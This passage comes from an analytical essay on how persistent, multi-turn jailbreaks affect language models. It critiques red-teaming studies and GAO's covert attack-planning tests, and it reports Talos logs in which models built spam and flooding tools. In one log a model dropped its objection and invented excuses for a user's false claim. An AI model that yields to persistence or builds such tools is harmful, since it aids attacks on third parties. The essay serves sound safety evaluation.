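*SIR* (2026), which attacks agents that operate a computer, gave both arms ten rounds but let only one use lessons from failed attempts. The feedback contributed to success in this study too.

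*CoER* (2026) has the most revealing control. It studies prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. With three injections allowed per case, the attack succeeded in 29.57% of cases without feedback and 38.75% with it. When the attacker instead received feedback from other tasks, as a placebo, the attack succeeded in 35.97% of cases.

About 70% of the apparent benefit of feedback therefore appeared even when the feedback was about something else. Reading any record of past attempts may have taught the attacker about the target in general, or may have led it to vary its approach. The correct feedback added the remaining 2.8 points. Treating the arms as separate samples of 1,187 cases gives that difference a margin of error of about four points, so it could be chance. The experiment used one random seed.

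Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence for restricted content in chat. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, they attribute most of their attack's advantage at equal query budgets to remembering failed attempts. They tested models from 2024, and one of their two test sets was so small that a single request changed the success rate by nearly seven percentage points.

An average gain can also come from one small part of a test. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed tens of thousands of attacks on AI agents that can make payments, about half as single messages and half as conversations. Across six categories of attack, 10 of the single-message replays and 130 of the conversations led to a payment the agent should not have made. One category accounted for 112 of the 130. The other five together had 9 such payments from single messages and 18 from conversations. Reporting only the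 overall thirteenfold increase would therefore overstate how much more dangerous conversations are in general.

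## What current models do under repeated attempts and under single ones

HarmBench and AILuminate, two widely used safety tests, judge a model by its replies to single messages. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared results from single prompts with results from conversations for 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total. In the conversations, an attacker who could adapt to the replies made 6,986 attacks.

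Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with single prompts and 24.68% of the time over multiple turns. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. For Amazon's three Nova models, multi-turn attacks succeeded much less often than single prompts.

The table covers nine of the models. Its last column, calculated from the single-prompt rate $p$, gives the most that five independent tries could achieve, $1-(1-p)^5$, if every request were equally difficult.

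| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference (points) | Upper limit for five independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 | 63.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 | 74.6% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 | 99.5% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 | 99.4% |
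| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 | 10.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 | 87.5% |

The other six models, four from Anthropic and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 16.20%.

GPT-5.4 looks far safer than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but far less safe in conversations, so a buyer choosing between them could pick either one depending on which test they used.

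A setting can matter as much as the choice of model. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast works through a problem before it answers, and its multi-turn rate was 44.83 points lower than with reasoning off. Reasoning may help the model detect where a conversation is heading, but Conley and Chang did not test the cause. A company that turns reasoning off to get faster answers may make the model much less safe without its customers being able to tell.

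The attacker's strategy made less difference than the choice of model. Averaged over the models, the success rates of five strategies ranged only from 20.04% to 29.89%. Within each strategy, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Much of that spread must come from Grok with reasoning off, which did badly against all five strategies.

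### What the difference measures

The Nova results show that persistence alone can't explain the difference between the two columns. Further tries at the same requests can't lower the share that succeed at least once. If Cisco's attackers had opened with the same 2,006 prompts and then kept trying, Nova Lite's multi-turn rate would have been about 64% or more. It was 28.87%, so the tests must have differed in something else as well, such as the requests, their wording or what counted as a success.

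Conley and Chang do not say that both tests used the same requests, and they report different categories for each. The single-prompt results cover content such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder, forest exploitation and branded content. If the multi-turn requests were easier for Nova to refuse, they may also have been easier or harder for every other model, so the increases are as hard to interpret as the decreases.

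Many of the single prompts already contained some manipulation, such as impersonation or paraphrase, and Cisco's team chose them partly for their high success rates. The most effective type of single prompt succeeded 37.50% of the time across all the models. Cisco therefore compared manipulation in one message with manipulation over several, and a single-shot refusal test with plain requests would probably have given lower rates.

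Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) reports that attacks on the model succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline, 61.0% with single-turn jailbreak methods and 78.5% with multi-turn ones. Most of the increase came from manipulating a single message, and using several turns added 17.5 points. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, began this quick, targeted assessment within half an hour of GPT-5.2's release, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Its multi-turn rate is also 55 points above Cisco's for the same model, which shows that such rates mean little without details of the test.

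Repetition could also account for some of Cisco's increases. Conley and Chang give no turn limit, but press accounts of Cisco's work mention five turns. Five independent tries could have raised Claude Opus 4.5's rate to at most 10.5%, close to the 11.16% that Cisco measured. Grok's rate with reasoning off was also close to its maximum. GPT-5.4's rate was nearly twice its maximum, so either its multi-turn requests were easier or the conversations had an effect beyond repetition. Because requests vary in difficulty, repetition would produce rates below these maximums, and the calculation can't show that it caused the increase for any model.

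The results are also uncertain because the 6,986 attacks come from only 1,456 conversations, with about 4.8 attacks in each and 97 conversations per model. Attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. If all the attacks were independent, the margin of error for GPT-5.4's 24.68% would be about four points either way. If each conversation amounts to one observation, the margin is nearly nine points. The increase for GPT-5.4 is larger than either margin, but the order of the models between 11% and 16% could easily be due to chance.

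The success rate per attack also differs from the rate per conversation. With an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation, an 11.16% success rate per attack could mean that anywhere from 11% to 54% of conversations contain at least one success, depending on how the successes cluster.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that can make a finished product safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions used on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Cisco's rates are therefore more relevant to a company building on the bare model than to someone using a developer's own chat product.

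Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), its earlier study of models with downloadable weights, advised organisations to consider "advanced AI security solutions", including defences against multi-turn attacks. Cisco sells such a product, AI Defense. In November 2026, Chang and Varakantam announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that the product would use a model from Anthropic, one of the developers Cisco had tested. Chang is also an author of the May report.

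A commercial interest makes it more important that outsiders can check the figures, even though it doesn't make them wrong. The report is weak in this respect. Its success rates rely on labels from Cisco's own testing process, and Conley and Chang did not recheck those labels, give an error rate for them, or say how many came from people.

### The 88% in the headlines

In July 2026, The Next Web published *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, with "Attack success rates hit 88%" also in the headline. A reader would conclude that some model provided information about biological weapons 88% of the time.

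The figure is almost certainly the May report's highest rate across all kinds of request, which was 88.30% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. The article gives a range of 8% to 88% for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and the May report gives 7.89% to 88.30% for 15 models from the same five companies.

The May report gives no rate for biological weapons. A rate for a single model would hardly have been useful, because most categories had only five attacks per model, and a rate based on five attacks can only be a multiple of 20%.

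The article also describes a demonstration, first reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. This is evidence that such failures happen, but it doesn't show how often, and the 88% figure is for a model from a different company.

### One persuasive message or a search

A fairer comparison would use the same requests throughout. Franco (2026) did this with newer models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, testing Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on up to 7,826 harmful requests and adding Fable 5.1 in a later round.

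One attack reworded each request persuasively and sent it once. Another, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), wrote several versions, dropped the weak ones and developed the rest for up to three rounds. Franco also used PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each failure, and a set of fixed ways of disguising requests, such as encoding them. Five judge models from different developers reviewed every apparent success, which counted only if at least four classified the reply as harmful.

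| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR, on part of the list | 7.66% | 4.70% | No test |
| Fixed disguises, per attempt | 0.17% | 0.04% | No test |
| Share of messages that got any reply (persuasion and TAP) | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| One persuasive message, counting only those with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
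| TAP, counting only those with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

TAP and PAIR refine a prompt across new conversations, so the target model never sees its own earlier refusals. The table can show what a user gains by trying different wordings, but not what happens as a conversation gets longer.

The gain from repeated attempts depended heavily on the model. TAP succeeded on twelve times as many requests as the single persuasive message for Fable 5, but on only 15% more for Fable 5.1. An evaluator who tested only one of these models could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how much persistence matters for other models.

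Franco attributes most of the remaining failures to attacks that respond to the model's refusals. But TAP writes its first round of prompts before it has seen any reply, and that round produced about half of its successes: 247 of 477 for Fable 5 and 364 of 670 for Fable 5.1. Those successes owe nothing to feedback. They came from trying several wordings at once. (The totals differ somewhat from the counts behind the table, which are 393 and 685, so the shares are approximate.)

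The final check by the judges mattered for PAIR because the five judges confirmed only 15.5% of the Opus 4.8 replies that the scorer inside the PAIR loop had flagged as harmful, compared with 54.4% for TAP.

Fable 5 returned nothing in response to 44% of the messages. Franco interprets this as the model declining to engage, and concludes that Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP comes mostly from refusing more often. However, a model that refuses normally writes a refusal, so the empty replies look more like the result of a filter.

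Fable 5 has such filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the model's safeguards detect queries on some sensitive topics and pass them to Opus 4.8. If that happened during the test, some of the replies credited to Fable 5 came from Opus 4.8. If the test setup did not support the handover, the blocked messages may have come back empty, which would help explain why Fable 5's success rate on cybersecurity requests was only 0.28%, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8.

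Counting only the messages that got a reply doesn't solve the problem, because a filter presumably stops the most obviously harmful messages. The messages that reached Fable 5 are therefore not comparable with those that reached Opus 4.8. The rates in the last two rows are still useful for judging how the model behaves if a filter lets a message through.

Fable 5.1 had the highest rate of the three for both attacks. This could mean that an update made the model less safe, or that the newer attacking model Franco used against it was a better attacker. Franco argues against the second explanation, partly because the difference under TAP disappears among messages that got a reply. However, the table still shows a smaller difference among those messages, between 9.74% and 12.07%. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question.

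Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, offer some support for a decline, but only on single requests. Franco's results show a similar pattern, with a large change for the single message and a smaller one for the search.

The decline was also uneven across types of request. Under TAP, the success rate for requests about child safety fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, while the rate for criminal and economic requests rose from 2.9% to 11.3%. Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 4.8 when four of the five judges must agree, but better when one is enough. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate regardless of how many judges had to agree.

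### Scripted conversations

Cisco's attackers could respond to what the model said. *MultiBreak*, which Song, Liu and colleagues released in May 2026, contains 10,389 conversations, each consisting of two to six user messages written in advance. The model's replies are added to the conversation history and can influence its later replies, but they don't change the user's next message.

In the reading-app test, the scripted questions might cover the last chapter, then the family, then "which sister leaves?" The third question follows naturally if the assistant has mentioned a departure, but makes little sense if it declined the first two. A person would have tried something else at that point, so a scripted test tends to miss failures that a persistent user would find.

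A scripted test sends every model exactly the same messages, so a difference between two models can't come from one having faced a better attacker. Scripts are also easy to rerun after each update and good for catching a known weakness that has returned, but they give a poor estimate of how far a determined person would get.

Song and colleagues' method of building the collection also affects what its success rates mean. They trained models to write scripts and ran each script against five target models. They kept the scripts that succeeded often, rewrote the borderline ones and discarded the rest. Then they trained the script-writing models on the successful scripts and repeated the process.

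On GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, the scripts succeeded 74.8% or 80.4% of the time, depending on the judge. On a small DeepSeek model, the rates were 83.3% and 26.6% with the same two judges. The high rates are largely a result of selection, because Song and colleagues picked the scripts for their effectiveness. A typical user's conversation would succeed less often.

The same selection weakens *MultiBreak*'s comparison of single messages with conversations. The conversations' advantage grew with the number of turns, and the largest increase in any category was 44.8 points, at six turns. But the conversations had been selected over several rounds, and the single prompts, which came from another program, apparently had not. The analysis also covered only the five categories with the lowest single-prompt rates, where chance alone would make some increase likely. A fair test would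 select both kinds of attack on one set of models and compare them on another.

The scripts will also become easier to resist. Song and colleagues chose them for their effect on models from 2025 and earlier, so a newer model may do well only because its weaknesses are different. Developers can also train on the collection because it is public. A low score on *MultiBreak* is then evidence that the model resists those particular scripts, and a test with an adaptive attacker would still be necessary.

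### What developers report about newer models

Developers also run their own multi-turn tests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol.

That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's figure isn't comparable with Cisco's 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It covers one subject and counts refusals, while Cisco's covers many subjects and counts successful attacks. A reply that doesn't refuse but is useless to an attacker would lower Astra's score without raising an attack success rate.

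Anthropic's recent results mostly show little change from one model to the next. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6, on which Cisco measured a multi-turn rate of 13.36%. It also found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 in tests covering its usage policy, users' wellbeing, child safety and bias. The older outside figures are therefore plausibly still roughly right for the newer models. The outside tests still need repeating, because the Fable results show that one update can change particular categories substantially even when the overall results look stable.

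Developers also change their tests. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its set of multi-turn conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with new attacks. That makes the test more realistic, but new scores can't be compared directly with scores from the old version. To compare a new model with an older one, the developer has to run the older model on the new version too.

Many of the outside results are now out of date:

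| Study | Models it tested | Newer models it does not describe |
|---|---|---|
| Conley and Chang, May 2026 | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4; Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models; Gemini 3 Pro; Grok 4.1 Fast; Amazon Nova | GPT-6 Astra; Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and the Fable models; Gemini 3.8 Flash; Grok 4.6 |
| Franco, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 |
| *MultiBreak*, May 2026 | GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three small open models | All the commercial models in the two rows above |

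Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), is newer than any Claude model in these three studies. The older figures still apply to products that run the older models, which companies often keep for some time after a new release. They are also good evidence that a model with a low single-prompt rate can have a much higher multi-turn rate.

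### What a published result should state

Conley and Chang propose that developers publish multi-turn success rates for each attack strategy whenever they release a model. This would be useful because a low average can hide a serious weakness to one strategy. They also suggest that anyone deploying a model review it first if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

The 15-point rule would pass Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold but by only nine points, and would flag Nova 2 Lite even though it had the lowest multi-turn rate of all. A limit on the multi-turn rate itself would better reflect what buyers care about. A large gap in either direction would then be a reason to check whether the two tests were comparable.

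Their third proposal is to hold back a release if the success rate for any of the most effective types of single prompt rises by more than three points. They chose three because the largest margin of error for any model's single-prompt rate was 2.11 points. But that margin applies to all 2,006 prompts together. A type with 200 prompts and a success rate around 30% has a margin of more than six points, so a three-point rise could easily be chance.

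Most of the difficulties in interpreting these studies come from missing or mismatched details. The next table lists the ones that matter most.

| What a reader needs to know | Conley and Chang | Franco | *MultiBreak* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the single and repeated tests use the same requests? | They don't say | Yes, for persuasion and TAP | Same aims, but different selection |
| Were the single prompts plain requests? | No, many were manipulative | No | No |
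| Could the attacker respond to replies? | Yes | Yes, with TAP and PAIR | No |
| Could the model see earlier turns? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How many tries did the attacker have? | No stated limit | Up to three rounds for TAP, 12 for PAIR | Two to six scripted messages, run up to ten times |
| Who judged success? | Cisco's existing labels, with no error rate | Five models, with no large human check | Several models, with a human check of a sample |

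A full report would also name the exact model version, the date, the reasoning setting, and any system prompt or filter. It would give the number of separate conversations behind each rate and count empty or blocked replies separately from written refusals. If it also included a plain request and a set of independent retries for each item on the list, readers could see how much of an increase came from manipulation, from repetition, and from the conversation.

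Official guidance calls for much less detail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends adversarial testing in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and the accompanying generative AI profile. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require robustness and cybersecurity testing for high-risk systems from December 2027. According to Conley and Chang, none of these documents specifies whether tests should use single prompts or conversations.

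The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a separate, voluntary code, comes closer. It calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and for evaluations that match what realistic misusers could get out of a model. Such misusers try more than once, so a developer would struggle to meet the second requirement by testing only single prompts. The code leaves developers to justify how many turns and retries are enough.

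## Persistent users outside the laboratory

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), each produced a plan in under 12 hours that the agency judged feasible. Unlike Cisco, which tested bare models, the investigators used commercial products with their safeguards in place.

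### Four tests by government investigators

GAO picked the four platforms with the most users and randomly assigned each to one of two tasks. It asked two for help with a mass-casualty attack and two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. GAO identifies the platforms only by letter in its results, so readers can't compare companies.

The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards in every test. These included refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators then got past them with common techniques. A product that went on to produce a plan could easily have passed a single-shot refusal test.

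The twelve-hour limit is much longer than the 30 minutes per behaviour that Li, Han and colleagues gave their professional testers. It is hard to compare with a laboratory limit on the number of attempts, because the hours include time spent reading and thinking, and one person may send ten messages in an hour while another sends a hundred. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

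Experts advised the investigators on which parts of the plans they could safely check. The investigators then checked those parts through research, surveillance and interviews, including one with a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). These checks are better than an automated judge, but a feasible plan can still fail, and GAO couldn't test how often these plans would succeed.

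Each platform was tested only once. If all four had the same chance of failing, four failures in four tests would rule out a chance below about 47% at the 95% confidence level. For any one platform, a single failure rules out only a chance below 5%. The tests therefore show that a determined person could get a plan from each product, but they give little idea of how often that would happen.

The tests also leave open how much the platforms helped. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new", but the platforms put it together within hours rather than weeks or months. That would be a large saving of time, but GAO did not measure it by giving the same task to comparable people who had only a search engine. The investigators also spent hours steering the conversations, so they may have contributed to the quality of the plans.

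A real plotter would also risk being caught. OpenAI bans users who seek help with violence, tries to stop them from opening new accounts, and refers some cases to the police. GAO tested whether a user could obtain a plan, not whether that user would be banned or reported for asking.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems and expand their safeguards, and that they use several layers of protection. ABC News reports that all four said they had made improvements since the spring. The same techniques may therefore work less easily now, though only repeating the tests could confirm that. The layers of protection are less reassuring, since the investigators had already got past whatever layers the products had at the time.

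Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, concluded that misuse is a growing risk to the country. He may be right, but one round of tests can't show that the risk is growing. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, said that without action by Congress, a major attack planned with AI would eventually happen. She plans hearings on AI risks in January 2027 (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

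### What criminals' logs record

GAO's investigators were posing as criminals, but real criminals sometimes leave records too, because AI coding tools log the user's prompts on the machine where they run. Some hackers accidentally exposed these logs online, and Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, collected and read them, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

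In August 2026, Cisco Talos reported that safeguards had given little protection. Most of the users got the models to comply without sophisticated tricks, often just by claiming they were entitled to do the work, so many of them hardly had to persist.

When a model did object, the outcomes varied. The log closest to repeated corrective prompting came from someone building a system to send bulk email to millions of addresses. The model warned that most of the recipients had never signed up and that the messages would mislead them. The user disputed the legal point, and the model conceded part of it but kept its main objection. The user then made one more claim, without evidence, about where the addresses came from, and the model withdrew its objection entirely. The file names contradicted the user's claim, but the model invented an explanation for them.

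In another conversation, the model began to object as the user persisted. The user, who had little programming knowledge, asked for a tool that could knock servers offline by flooding them with traffic, supposedly to test their own defences. The model built a basic version, but the user's complaints and requests for changes gradually made the real purpose clearer. The model kept objecting however often the user repeated the cover story.

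Laboratory tests have found that safety declines over long conversations, but here the history made the model more cautious. By then the user already had the basic tool. A test that judged only the last reply would have recorded a refusal, and a safeguard that stopped the conversation at that point would have been too late to prevent the main failure.

A third user spent a long time trying to persuade a model that refused, then switched to one without safeguards, which quickly did the work. The first model's refusals delayed the operation but did not stop it from copying a database with details of more than 1,300 people.

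The harm caused by the models' compliance is harder to estimate, and some of the operations achieved very little. In one, a model wrote and ran a program that tried about 1.9 million passwords without finding one that worked. The bulk email system had faulty authentication throughout the recorded period, so Gmail began limiting its messages, and the model spent much of its time fixing its own earlier mistakes.

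AI may contribute little to a successful operation, even when the machine used for it is full of AI logs. One hacker had as many as 582 hijacked computers mining cryptocurrency and received payments from the mining. The hacker used AI to run servers, but the recovered conversations don't directly connect AI to the mining software.

Cisco Talos found that what users could build depended largely on their existing skill. Novices produced tools that technically worked but couldn't improve them much, while skilled users built sophisticated systems. If that holds generally, the average amount of help a model gives matters less than who receives it. A model might turn many novices into low-skilled hackers and make a few experts far more productive.

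The logs can't be used to estimate a success rate, because they come from people careless enough to expose them, and someone who gave up after one refusal would have left little to find. The analysts also couldn't always tell criminals from security researchers, who do much of the same work with permission. In several conversations that appeared to involve novices, the models' replies often included a demand for proof of permission, but users sometimes got past it just by repeating the same justification. Cisco's commercial interest in AI security is a reason for caution here too, but the detailed cases are more informative than its general claim that safeguards accomplished little.

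### Long conversations without an attacker

Many people who keep a conversation going for hours or weeks want company, reassurance or help with a crisis. They are not trying to bypass safeguards and may not know that any exist.

In August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT, as Edwards (2025) recounts in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. OpenAI published a statement about people using ChatGPT in acute crises on the day the *New York Times* reported on the lawsuit.

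OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

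This is an unusually direct admission from a developer, and it is consistent with the laboratory evidence. It doesn't give a rate, or a length at which the problem starts. It is a general statement about the product, so it doesn't establish what caused any particular death.

A conversation can also do harm without any request for restricted content. OpenAI describes a user who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells the model that they have become invincible and can drive around the clock. If the model responds with curiosity, it may strengthen the belief. A judge that looks only for dangerous instructions would not flag the reply.

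OpenAI later updated GPT-5 and reported that the share of replies meeting its standards rose from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional dependence, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also reported that the model was over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations.

A user's risk under a 95% safety rate depends on whether the rate is measured per conversation or per reply. A per-conversation rate means that 5% of conversations contain an unsafe reply, but with a per-reply rate, a conversation with 20 replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one, assuming failures are independent.

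In May 2026, OpenAI announced a change aimed at risks that emerge slowly. When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a separate model now writes short factual notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. ChatGPT can consult these notes in later conversations, so it may give a more careful answer to a question that looks harmless on its own. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

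OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the results of internal tests on deliberately difficult cases:

| Where the signs of danger appeared | Type of risk | Improvement in safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% |
| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Suicide and self-harm | 39% |
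| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Harm to others | 52% |

These appear to be relative improvements, and OpenAI does not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 20% to 30%, which would leave most replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note could make ChatGPT treat an innocent user with suspicion in the next conversation. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

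The tests measured what ChatGPT wrote in conversations designed to resemble real crises, not whether real people came to less harm. OpenAI describes the problem as a difficult, long-term challenge and says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

### The dispute over significance

Those who see persistence as a serious threat point out that someone trying to misuse a model has no reason to stop at the first refusal. The Next Web reports that Amy Chang of Cisco has said no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. GAO had already written in *Science & Tech Spotlight* (December 2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, and its covert tests later gave four examples.

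Authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, according to ABC News. These cases show that some violent people consult chatbots, but not that the gunmen had to argue with the model or would have done less harm without it.

The opposing argument is that such people could manage without a model. The newsletter *Control Plane* points out that an organised group intent on building a bomb would probably find the information elsewhere if ChatGPT refused, and would still have to gather the materials and assemble them. The model's help may also be poor. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model.

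The reader who wanted to know how the novel ends is in a similar position. The book is in the library, so the assistant's rule delays the reader by an afternoon at most. The rule fails if the assistant reveals the ending, but that hardly changes what the reader can find out.

This argument is weaker for the programs in the Talos logs than for information, because the models wrote the code, ran it and fixed it when it broke. A person who can look up how an attack works may still lack the skill or patience to carry it out. *Control Plane* makes the related point that a refusal may not stop an organised group, but an easy source of help might make some unstable people capable of something they would never otherwise have attempted.

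Stricter safeguards also make models refuse more legitimate requests, which is harder to justify if the safeguards prevent little harm. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

The dispute is about what restricted content lets a person do that they couldn't do before, so both sides can accept every success rate in the laboratory studies and still disagree.

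### Measuring added help

Suppose that $n_0$ people would attempt some harmful act without the model, each with a chance $p_0$ of success, and that $n_1$ people would attempt it with the model, each with a chance $p_1$. The number of additional successes is then

$$\Delta = n_1 p_1 - n_0 p_0$$

If 100 people would try with or without the model, and it raises each person's chance of success from 5% to 6%, it adds one expected success. If it also encourages another 200 people to try, the expected total rises from 5 to 18, an increase of 13. The first calculation reflects the view that the model adds little, and the second reflects the worry about scale, although both assume the same increase in each person's chance.

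A randomised trial could measure the two chances. Researchers would give people of similar skill the same task and assign them by lot to different tools. They would need a harmless task that calls for the same abilities, or would have to stop at the parts that experts can safely check, as GAO did. Experts who don't know which tools a person used would grade the results. Four groups would answer most of the questions in the dispute:

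| What the group may use | What its results would show |
|---|---|
| A search engine | How far people get without a chatbot |
| A search engine and the product, asking each question once | How much the product adds when users accept refusals |
| A search engine and the product, with as many follow-ups as they like | How much persistence adds to that |
| A search engine and a freely downloadable model | How much a user could get after leaving the product |

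If persistent users of the product did no better than people with a search engine, the jailbreaks would add little for that task and those users. If they did much better than people who accepted refusals, persistence would deserve the attention evaluators give it. The downloadable model matters because the hacker switched models when the first one refused. If the downloadable model works as well as the product, stronger safeguards on the product alone would mainly move misuse elsewhere, although the models' combined effect could still be large.

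The trial should record whether each person succeeds and how long they take. GAO claims that the platforms save weeks or months, and a trial that stopped everyone after 12 hours would show only that the people with search engines hadn't finished. The trial should also report results for novices and experts separately because, judging by the Talos logs, the two groups seem to gain very different things.

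Such trials would need to be large. A trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success rate from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. It needs about 2,300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 2%. A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the model adds nothing, especially for tasks where few people succeed with any tool.

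Even a large trial couldn't measure $n_1$, because everyone in it tries the task at the researchers' request. Evidence about how many more people would try has to come from providers and the police, and is hard to interpret. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The referrals were for conversations that alarmed the company, and some of those users would presumably have had the same intentions without a chatbot.

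For someone in distress, the relevant comparison is mostly with how that person would have fared if the model had responded safely, rather than with what a search engine would have returned. A sentence that may do little harm on a web page may do a great deal when it comes from a companion the person has confided in for months. Counting publicly available facts can't show how the person would have fared with a safe response.

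## Defences, and how to check that they work

To get restricted content through persistence, a user needs a model that will eventually write it, a reply that gets past any filters, enough feedback to improve the next attempt, and the chance to try again. Developers and researchers have built defences against each of these.

### Training on whole conversations

Safety training on single requests often carries over poorly to conversations, so the obvious remedy is to train on conversations. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) paired the model they wanted to protect with a second model trained to attack it. They had the two hold conversations of up to five turns, then trained both further on the results. They repeated this three times, adding 1,000 harmless prompts to each round to keep the protected model useful.

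The hard part is working out which reply to correct. If a conversation ends in restricted content, the real mistake may have come two turns earlier, in an answer that looked harmless. MTSA goes back to the earlier turn, takes two possible replies, $r$ and $r'$, and continues the conversation from each to its end. A reward model scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness, and training minimises

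$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r' \mid s)}\right] - \left[R - R'\right]\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the model's probabilities before and after the update, $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the two endings, and $\eta$ controls how much one update can change the model. The reply that led to the better ending becomes more likely, and the increase depends on how much better that ending was. In the reading app, training would favour a plain refusal over "the last chapter is bittersweet" if that reply usually led to the reader learning who leaves.

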